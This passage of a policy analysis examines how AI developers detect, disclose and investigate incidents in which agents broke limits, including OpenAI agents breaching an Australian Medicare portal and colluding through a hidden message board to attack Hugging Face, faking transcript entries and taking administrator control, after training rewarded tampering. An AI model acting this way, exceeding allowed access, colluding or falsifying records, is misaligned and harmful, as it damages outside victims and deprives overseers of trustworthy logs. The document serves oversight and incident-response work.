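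Giving this job to one official fixes part of what went wrong in June, when no single office was in charge of receiving reports. It also puts a defence official in charge of designing the system and an intelligence chief in charge of the Force. Both have the security clearances to handle dangerous details, but their departments are used to secrecy, and most of the people an agent might harm are civilians.

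### What silence could cost

A company that ignores the October demand faces no fine, but the Commerce Department can issue another export-control letter, and agencies can stop buying the company's products. The FTC can also sue companies for deceptive practices. If a signatory publicly promised controls it didn't have, the FTC could argue that it had deceived its customers. The FTC would find it harder to make that argument against a company that made no such promise.

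Reporting also carries a legal risk. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime even in a voluntary report, whereas staying silent generally isn't unless another law requires disclosure. Honest mistakes aren't crimes under this rule, but cautious lawyers may still want to confirm every fact before the company reports. That could take weeks, and the Force wants to hear immediately. A published form with a space for "suspected but not confirmed" would help companies report early without vouching for facts they haven't checked.

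### What NIST, the NSA and CISA tell companies to do

The ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are the most detailed federal instrument. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but those that deploy such agents can use them too. NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, and considers them particularly important for those who defend military systems or defence contractors.

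Most of the technical advice concerns limiting what an agent can do before anything goes wrong:

- Give each agent only the data, tools and access that its task requires, and tell it clearly what is out of bounds.
- Use single-use infrastructure where possible, and let agents communicate with each other only through intended channels.
- Route network traffic through a monitored gateway, and preferably let agents reach only an approved list of addresses.
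- Find and restrict the ways an agent could keep itself running, especially by copying a model's weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it.
- Decide in advance how to respond to specific scenarios, automate the response, and build a way to stop an agent quickly.
- Test these controls with human and AI attackers before relying on them, but use AI attackers only where they couldn't harm critical systems if they strayed.

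An approved list containing only the practice form would almost certainly have stopped Anthropic's model from submitting the visa applications. The agencies also tell companies to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A company that follows this advice would have several barriers, so one mistake in the list wouldn't by itself let an agent out.

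Companies should also prepare their staff with criteria for recognising an incident, a way to score its severity, and drills that cover reporting as well as the technical response. They should set up a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has affected them, and work with independent auditors and evaluators. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so for now each company has to create its own. Two companies could grade the same breakout differently and so respond to it differently.

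While agents are running, the company should watch for unexpected activity and check that its monitors work and are secure. If an incident occurs, it should collect evidence, shut down the unwanted activity, and strengthen its containment before letting agents resume. The last three practices, which cover reporting, are to coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. Hoefer writes that the document creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to all three agencies.

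The practices define a near miss broadly, as any event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident (an agent breaking its operator's limits), even if nobody was in danger. Many of the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing in September could qualify, too many for three agencies to usefully read as individual reports. Developers would do better to report serious cases individually and send totals for the rest.

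The agencies' descriptions of what counts as an incident also differ slightly. The joint document covers an agent that crosses its limits even if no one outside is affected, while the NSA's press release refers to actions "with real-world impacts". An engineer who had read only the press release might not report an agent that escaped its test environment but stayed inside the company's network. NIST's guidance may become clearer, since the agency plans to update its general guidelines on cybersecurity incident response and is considering new resources for model developers.

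### The December deadlines

On 3 December the leaders of the Force and of the AI companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The six signatories are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

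The companies have four weeks to hire auditors, and that deadline falls a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors can start by examining logs and interviewing staff, but they can't judge compliance until they have the standards. They could also improve reporting by finding incidents that a company missed or chose not to disclose. Those findings would help the government only if the auditor's contract allows it to share them outside the company.

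### Speed and flexibility

The best argument for the voluntary approach is speed. The administration went from a signed accord to dated commitments in about nine weeks. New York's RAISE Act, by comparison, takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. Officials can also change a voluntary process when a new kind of incident appears, without waiting for a legislature to amend a definition.

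The federal requests also cover far more than the state laws, which generally don't require a report when an agent enters an outside company's server and harms nobody. But the October demand calls for immediate disclosure, and the federal practices treat such a break-in as a control incident that the developer should report. The developer could legally refuse both requests.

It is too early to say how much the requests have changed companies' behaviour. Anthropic reported the visa applications before the Force issued its demand, so the demand can't have prompted the report. The company contacted the State Department more than a week after discovering the incidents. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a faster report if the state's law had been in force and had covered the incident.

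### Unpublished rules and licensing in practice

Critics object that companies and the public can't see the rules. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). A developer that doesn't know the standard can't be sure of meeting it, and its competitors can't tell whether officials treat everyone alike.

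Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Under the order, developers don't need permission to release a model, but the government has shown that it can take one off the market within a day, so they have good reason to seek approval anyway. An ordinary licensing law would at least give them published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to appeal. The administration's defenders can reply that it has used export controls this way only once and lifted them in under three weeks, but developers remember the threat even if the government never uses it again.

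This threat encourages some reports and discourages others. A developer that expects a cloud provider or a rival to find the same flaw has reason to report first. Anthropic, for example, was in a weak position once officials had heard about Fable 5 from Amazon. If nobody else is likely to find the flaw, a developer that reports it risks a shutdown it could probably avoid by staying silent. The government most needs reports of these flaws, since it has no other way to learn of them.

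The critics are right that the rules for reporting a flaw should be public, even though some details of the flaw have to stay secret until the developer fixes it. California and New York both keep incident reports confidential but publish the definitions, deadlines and penalties in their statutes. The Force could do the same in February by publishing what counts as an incident, who receives the report and how quickly, and what officials may do with it. It could also promise to treat a prompt report as a reason to use the mildest measure that works. It couldn't sensibly promise never to restrict a model, because some flaws may be dangerous enough to justify a restriction.

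At least one major developer wants binding rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026), calls for mandatory national safety requirements, including clear rules on reporting incidents. They would apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems. OpenAI was still working out which serious incidents a federal reporting duty should cover. That choice will determine how demanding the duty is, because a company can support mandatory reporting and rarely have to report anything, as is the case under California's law.

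### The bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major bills, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Developers would then know which office was in charge, and the power to block a model would come from a law written for that purpose. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer might still have to report the same incident to the federal government and several states.

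Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Under such a law, a company could tell the regulator what went wrong without showing that it had broken a federal safety rule. That might make companies more candid, but the regulator would also have less to enforce.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Applicants would have a strong reason to disclose known flaws, since officials who later found a hidden flaw would be less likely to trust their next application. The requirement would do less to reveal incidents during internal testing, when many of the 2026 break-ins happened.

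The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn of an incident without waiting for a report. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent incidents but can discourage candid reports because, as Hoefer notes, plaintiffs can use them as evidence. On-site evaluators would partly make up for this. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028.

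The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their proposals.

Even after Congress passes a reporting law, the duty to report may not begin for years. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), enacted in March 2022, will require operators in sectors such as energy and health to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once a detailed rule takes effect. That rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once it takes effect, a hospital or power company may have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but the agent's developer may have no matching duty.

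## Notifying the organisations a model has harmed

When an AI agent enters an outside computer system during internal tests, the agent's developer may be the only party with a record of it. The system's owner, such as a hospital, cannot report a break-in it does not know about. Contracts and the frontier AI laws usually do not entitle the owner to notice, and the White House's October demand for disclosure carries no penalty, so whether the owner finds out depends largely on the developer.

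In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 23 November the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from these documents.

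### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, run by the agency Services Australia, and gained access that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI and the government both say it reached no individual's records, but nobody independent has confirmed this.

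The table adds three later dates to Information Age's timeline. The Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), reported when Services Australia alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, and when it first asked OpenAI for details. The date of the public announcement comes from Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

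| Canberra time | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | At most 54 days |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | At least 29 days |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 35½ hours |
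| 14 September | They start checking whether the vulnerability is real | 3 days, including a weekend |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency alerts the Signals Directorate | 1 day |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies have heard | 4 days |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 3 days |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 2 days |

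Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

### Dividing up the delay

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't notice the breach for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days without telling anyone in the Australian government. Once the government had been told, it took another nine days for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI's share of the delay is 83 days, or 90 per cent. If the count starts when OpenAI noticed the breach, its share is 29 of 38 days, or 76 per cent.

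Services Australia also failed to notice the agent during the first 54 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed with members of an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face break-in in July led the company to review billions of old training and evaluation runs.

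The 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI knew about a vulnerability in a government server and didn't tell the owner. Anyone else who found it could have used it. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and said Altman didn't mention the incident. Altman may not have known about it, which would suggest a different failure inside the company.

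The government's nine-day delay had several causes. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, but the first day's check either missed the email or had already taken place, and then came the weekend. Staff started work on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability in about a day. The news then took four more days to get from the technical agencies to the Prime Minister's office.

OpenAI's choice of channel also caused some of this delay. It emailed a public tip-off address, where reports queue alongside less serious ones. A phone call to Services Australia's head of security would probably have saved most of the first five days. OpenAI had offered a briefing in the email, but the agency took 12 days to ask for details. Gallagher said the government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September.

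### What OpenAI wrote to the agencies

OpenAI's five-paragraph email to Services Australia, signed "Best, OpenAI Security Team", opened by giving notice of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI Model activity" (Landymore, 2026, *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization*). The next lines make clear that a model had already used the vulnerability, but a busy reader could easily take the message for a routine bug report. Services Australia's staff first checked whether the vulnerability was valid, which is the normal response to a bug report. An intrusion also raises other questions, such as what the intruder took and whether it can return.

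OpenAI also wrote that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Eighteen days later it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to the text Gibson reproduces, the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI may have learned more by then, or it may have used "credentials" in two senses. Either way, the first statement gave the agency less reason to change its passwords and keys.

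The same review found that OpenAI's agents had accessed the websites of three other Australian agencies. OpenAI says it made all of these discoveries in mid-August, but it told the agencies at different times.

| Agency | What OpenAI says its agents obtained | Date of notice | Days after 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | 10 September | 29 |
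| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | 10 September | 29 |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Application settings, operational logs and website metadata | 18 September | 37 |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Statistics that appear to have been public | 24 September | 43 |

The last agency heard on the day Albanese went public.

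### Visa applications, a police tip and Gemini

Anthropic told the US State Department about its model's visa applications somewhat more than a week after discovering them, but it took far longer to discover them. It notified the department at least 130 days after the model filed the first applications in May. If Anthropic had discovered the May applications within a few weeks, it could probably have prevented the ones filed in August.

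Most of the delay in telling Philadelphia's police about the false tip also came before Anthropic noticed it. Hoefer writes that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. The State Department needed to know which applications to discard, and the police needed to know that the tip was false before an officer acted on it, but neither had a security flaw to fix. A false tip is therefore more urgent to report than a break-in at a statistics website, although it involves no hacking.

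Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The companies themselves may have been told sooner, since a developer can inform victims on the first day without making the incident public. Public silence is still harmful, because other organisations don't learn that they should check their systems, and rival developers don't get the kind of signal that led Anthropic to search its logs in July.

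### Disclosure targets and when the clock starts

In mid-September OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing what it calls misalignment, including cases where models act without authorisation. Companies can set disclosure targets in business days, but the event that starts the count matters more than the number of days. Suppose a target of notifying affected organisations within five business days had applied in the Medicare case. If the count started when the agent entered the portal, the notice would have been due on 26 June. If it started when the security team recorded the incident, the notice would have been due on 19 August, 22 days before OpenAI sent its email. If it started when the investigation was complete, the target would not have made the notice any earlier, because OpenAI was still describing its findings as provisional in late September.

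A developer can't promise to meet the first of these deadlines, because it can't report what it hasn't noticed. The second is reasonable, but like the reporting laws, it sets no time limit for finding an incident. A better commitment would also include a target for detection, such as a one-week limit for reviewing every test that had internet access.

Counting in business days also makes a delay look shorter. The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email contain only 20 American working days. Time zones can add to the delay. A notice sent from San Francisco at 3 p.m. on a Friday arrives in Canberra at 8 a.m. on Saturday, so the developer has met its target even though the recipient may not read the notice until Monday. Hours are a better unit when the notice concerns an unpatched hole in a live system.

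A disclosure threshold can exclude an incident. OpenAI judged that the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its criterion for disclosure because the access "seemed consistent with public access" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). But OpenAI also acknowledges that its agents tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. The institute would presumably want to know about those attempts, if only to check that they had failed. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI's apology doesn't otherwise explain its thresholds, so an organisation that has heard nothing can't tell whether no agent touched its systems or OpenAI considered the contact too minor to mention.

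### Waiting for the facts

OpenAI waited because it wanted to give the agencies a full account. This reason has some merit, since a vague warning can cause an agency to shut down a useful service unnecessarily, and each false alarm makes the next warning easier to ignore. Attackers could also learn about a vulnerability from a leaked notice before anyone has fixed it. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, so even a modest error rate would have sent some of them looking for intrusions that never happened.

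The Medicare case, however, is weak evidence for waiting until the developer has a complete account before contacting the system's owner. OpenAI took at least 29 days and still sent an email that conflicted with its later account on whether the model had obtained credentials. Once Services Australia started checking, it confirmed the vulnerability in about a day. The owner is best placed to complete the account because it knows how the system is supposed to work and holds the server logs, so it can often settle questions that the developer can't.

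The scale of OpenAI's review is another reason to notify early. At or shortly before the hearing, the company said it was searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If it notifies each organisation only after it has finished investigating that organisation's case, the last ones could wait months. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

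Before sending the first notice, the developer should confirm that its model reached a real system rather than a simulated one, and find out who owns it. This might take a day or two. Further investigation after that can improve a second notice, but is rarely a good reason to delay the first. The main exception is when police ask for a delay, for instance because a criminal is using the same security flaw and they want to monitor the activity.

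### A procedure for giving notice

The failures in these cases suggest a procedure with six parts.

1. **Reach a named person, and let that person verify the caller.** The developer should phone the organisation's head of security and follow up in writing. It also needs to offer a way to check the call, such as a number published on its own website, because criminals will send fake notices with malicious "evidence" attached. The developer should treat notice as given only when someone confirms receipt. If nobody does within a few hours, it should try another route.

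2. **Send a first notice before the investigation ends.** It can be a few sentences long: a model reached this system at this time, this is what it seems to have done, and more will follow by a stated date. It should begin by calling the event an intrusion if it was one.

3. **Separate what is known from what is not.** "We found no evidence that the model took credentials" can mean that engineers searched every log or that they have barely started. The notice should specify what they searched. Until they have finished, "we have not ruled out that it took credentials" is more useful, because it prompts the recipient to replace them.

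4. **Give evidence that the recipient can check.** This includes exact times with the time zone, the network addresses the agent used, the pages it reached and the files it created, so that staff can match them to their own logs. Such evidence could also settle a dispute that remains open in Australia. Albanese said the agent wrote data to a database, OpenAI says it wrote files, and journalists at The Record suggested that the files may have been charts the portal produces routinely. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs.

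5. **Tell the national cyber authority at the same time.** The Australian Signals Directorate would then have heard on 10 September instead of 15 September, even with the email sitting unread at Services Australia. An authority can also check whether other agencies run the same vulnerable software. A private company may not want the government told about its security, so the developer could ask the company first, unless the hole puts others at risk.

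6. **Agree on a time for publication.** The Australian documents show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. After the Hugging Face break-in the order was reversed, and Smalley and Greig write that OpenAI confirmed the incident five days after Hugging Face had made it public. The two sides should set a date early, move it only if the hole is still open, and let a private victim decide whether the announcement names it.

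If OpenAI had followed this procedure from 12 August, it could have phoned Services Australia and the Signals Directorate by 14 August. Services Australia's staff, working at the pace they later managed, would then have confirmed the vulnerability by about 18 August, four weeks earlier than they did.

Companies are most likely to resist the fifth part, because bringing in an authority prevents a developer from dealing quietly with the victim. The developer may prefer to do that, and the victim often has its own reasons to avoid publicity. That is a good reason to make this part a legal requirement, as Australia is considering.

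### Australia's review and planned law

On the day Albanese announced the breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review. The review was to make recommendations on reporting duties, thresholds and pathways, and on whether existing offences and penalties deter such incidents. PM&C worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Services Australia had taken five days to pass on OpenAI's notice, so the review wasn't independent of the agencies it had to judge.

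PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", though it called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government for designing and testing its procedures around malicious hackers, not an agent that breaks in while researching skin medicines. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they didn't consider early on what it meant for policy and regulation. This explains why news of the incident was slow to reach the Prime Minister's office better than carelessness does, because a confirmed hole in a website with no personal data on it would have looked minor to a technical team.

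The third of the review's 18 recommendations is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. The fourth is to explore ways to support timely reporting, including of near misses. One option is to protect those who disclose, as Australia's "Limited Use" rules do by restricting how agencies may use information that a company shares about a cyber incident. The two recommendations complement each other because a company facing a short deadline has to report before its lawyers know how damaging the facts are.

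The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but this created no reporting duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the proposals set neither a reporting rule nor a start date. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. Albanese also promised a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and Reuters. Officials will consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. OpenAI won't face criminal penalties for the Medicare breach, and Albanese didn't directly answer when asked whether the company would have broken the proposed law.

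OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Their support commits them to little until the bill sets a threshold and a deadline. A law covering misaligned behaviour in general would be much broader than California's, and would almost certainly have applied to the Medicare breach. If it also covered failed attempts, OpenAI would have had to report the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

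The plans so far do not ensure that victims outside the Australian government are told of an incident. One of the six obligations under consideration is to notify that government rapidly of incidents. In the Medicare case in June, the victim was part of the government, so a report to the government would also have reached the victim, if slowly. If an agent broke into a private hospital in Perth, the developer could meet this obligation without contacting the hospital. The bill would need a separate duty to tell the victim, or a deadline for the regulator to pass the report on.

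## Preserving evidence and investigating the cause

A developer can often tell from a few log entries that its agent entered someone else's system. Finding out why takes much more evidence, including the agent's reasoning, the design of the test and how staff handled the first alerts. Some of this evidence can disappear within days.

### What investigators need

| Evidence | What it can show | How it gets lost |
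|---|---|---|
| Log of the agent's actions, with exact times | What the agent did, and in what order | The company deletes it on schedule, or the agent alters it |
| The agent's written reasoning | The reasons it gave before acting | It goes with the log, or the company withholds it as a trade secret |
| The exact model version | Whether the behaviour recurs, and what changes it | A newer version replaces it, or the company locks it away |
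| Test set-up: instructions, tools, network rules, scoring | Whether the task encouraged misbehaviour | Engineers repair it before copying it |
| Monitoring alerts | When the developer could have known | Staff close them as false alarms |
| Staff messages and decisions | Why nobody stopped the agent | Nobody writes them down, or lawyers keep them confidential |
| The victim's server logs | What the agent actually reached | They expire before the victim hears of the incident |

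Investigators need to know which version of the model was running so that they can rerun it from the moment before it went wrong. They copy the transcript (the record of the run) up to that point, change one detail and see whether the model still does the same thing. The product name isn't enough to identify the version, because developers update models without renaming them and test some versions they never release.

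Preserving a model can conflict with containing it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that was mainly responsible. This was a sensible precaution, but outside investigators couldn't question the model. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a sealed copy that investigators can run on an isolated computer.

### Retention periods and privacy

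OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would probably never have found out. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that a model had broken into an outside system in January. Both companies still had the records because the models were being trained or tested, and Anthropic says it generally keeps its benchmark test records.

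Companies keep much less data on what their customers do. Even for Fable 5, AWS keeps at most 30 days of traffic. Customers in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme will eventually hold their own records, so an investigator will need the customer's cooperation as well as the developer's.

These terms protect patients, clients and trade secrets, but they skew what the public knows about incidents. Most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 happened during training or testing, where developers keep records. Agents working for customers may well cause fewer incidents because they run with more safeguards, but nobody can confirm this because the logs have been deleted.

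A developer should stop all routine deletion as soon as it suspects an incident. This can't recover records it has already deleted, so the normal retention period has to be longer than incidents usually take to surface. A year would have covered all the cases above. For customers' agents, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the times, network addresses and types of action for a year and delete the content sooner.

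### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The other was an internal research model, trained to be highly persistent and not intended for release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet.

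METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on its production servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

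OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives most of the dates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a hacking test whose agents are using a message board; on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
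| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity inside OpenAI's network starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
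| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The decision on 27 June looks like its best chance to prevent the attack, because responders already knew about the message board and which test the agents came from. OpenAI reports that its incident response leaders still didn't grasp the message board's importance in early July. It doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. They may have seen the activity as an ordinary security alert, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. Their messages from 27 June would probably show their reasoning.

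### Tracing an agent to its developer

Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had attacked it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It still couldn't tell which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A server log shows the address of the last computer in a chain, which may belong to an unrelated company whose service the agent was using. Even if the victim recognises a model from the way it writes code, the victim still needs to find out who was running it, and thousands of customers may have access to that model.

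Investigators usually have to trace an attack backwards. The victim asks the owner of the last address which account was using it, and that account may lead to another service. Finally, a developer compares the times, file names and stolen passwords with its own logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection this way. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Together these clues were strong evidence, although any one of them might have been a coincidence.

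The comparison was possible because OpenAI happened to be investigating its own agents that week. A more reliable system would let a victim send the addresses, times and file names to one contact point, and each developer would search its logs for them. Developers could also have their agents sign web requests cryptographically. Signatures would help a website identify a well-behaved agent that makes a mistake, but an agent that has left its intended environment may send unsigned traffic through someone else's computer.

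Victims sometimes notice an incident before the developer does because they are watching the systems under attack, while the developer's evidence is among millions of unread transcripts. OpenAI had monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents much more than that of models in research tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Outside researchers can also find an incident first, since agents leave files and messages on public websites. The UK's AI Security Institute detected Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions because it was running the test itself.

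Many victims never notice an intrusion. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, and neither had detected anything. A small organisation that one agent enters with a weak password is much less likely to find out on its own than Hugging Face, a technology company that faced hundreds of agents over a weekend.

### What OpenAI and METR could see

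OpenAI had its own network logs, training records and staff, and could compare evidence with Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced that a board committee would oversee the review and that CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, was helping to check its findings. CrowdStrike was among the experts hired to help OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way because US law can then keep the experts' work confidential, so the public may never see what CrowdStrike wrote.

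METR's three-person team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They used AI agents to analyse most of the material, checked a small number of excerpts themselves, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The team took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

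The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The questions didn't cover the activity in May or the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. They also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards, response and repairs worked. METR therefore couldn't assess the decision of 27 June, even though it fell within the agreed dates.

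The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR revised its report significantly because of the larger set. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR back and providing more transcripts, but a less patient investigator, or one with a less willing host, would have published conclusions based on the first sample.

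Wijk and colleagues describe several problems with the evidence that remained:

- The transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Technical resets had erased some of the rest.
- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained faked entries, in which an agent made the record show one command while running another. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but a more skilful one might have escaped notice.
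- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks they probably didn't change the messages, but can't rule it out.
- The AI agents that METR used for its analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

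METR had little choice but to use AI to read the transcripts. Even if they averaged only a million tokens (about 750,000 words), one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. But if OpenAI had allowed it, the investigators could have had a rival developer's model check a sample, which would have reduced the risk of a model reviewing copies of itself too leniently.

### What the two reports found about causes

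OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The set of 898 exercises includes 198 (22 per cent) that no model has ever solved, and these account for 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training, where models had sometimes earned rewards for copying hidden answers or for tampering with their surroundings when the proper tools didn't work. Such tampering and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. The link to training is the most useful finding in either report because it identifies something OpenAI can change, but no outsider has published a check of it.

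METR agrees with OpenAI that impossible tasks led agents to cheat, but the two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already generate the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. If METR is right, hundreds of agents broke into a company largely to defeat a check that OpenAI hadn't switched on, and hiding the solutions better wouldn't have stopped them.

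The reports also seem to conflict over the faked records. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both could be true if OpenAI was referring to a different set of logs. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't raise the discrepancy beforehand.

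METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Both gaps make it harder to judge how much worse the attack could have been.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and found three incidents the next day among 141,006 test runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organization that had not yet started work, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access. These runs contained the January incident.

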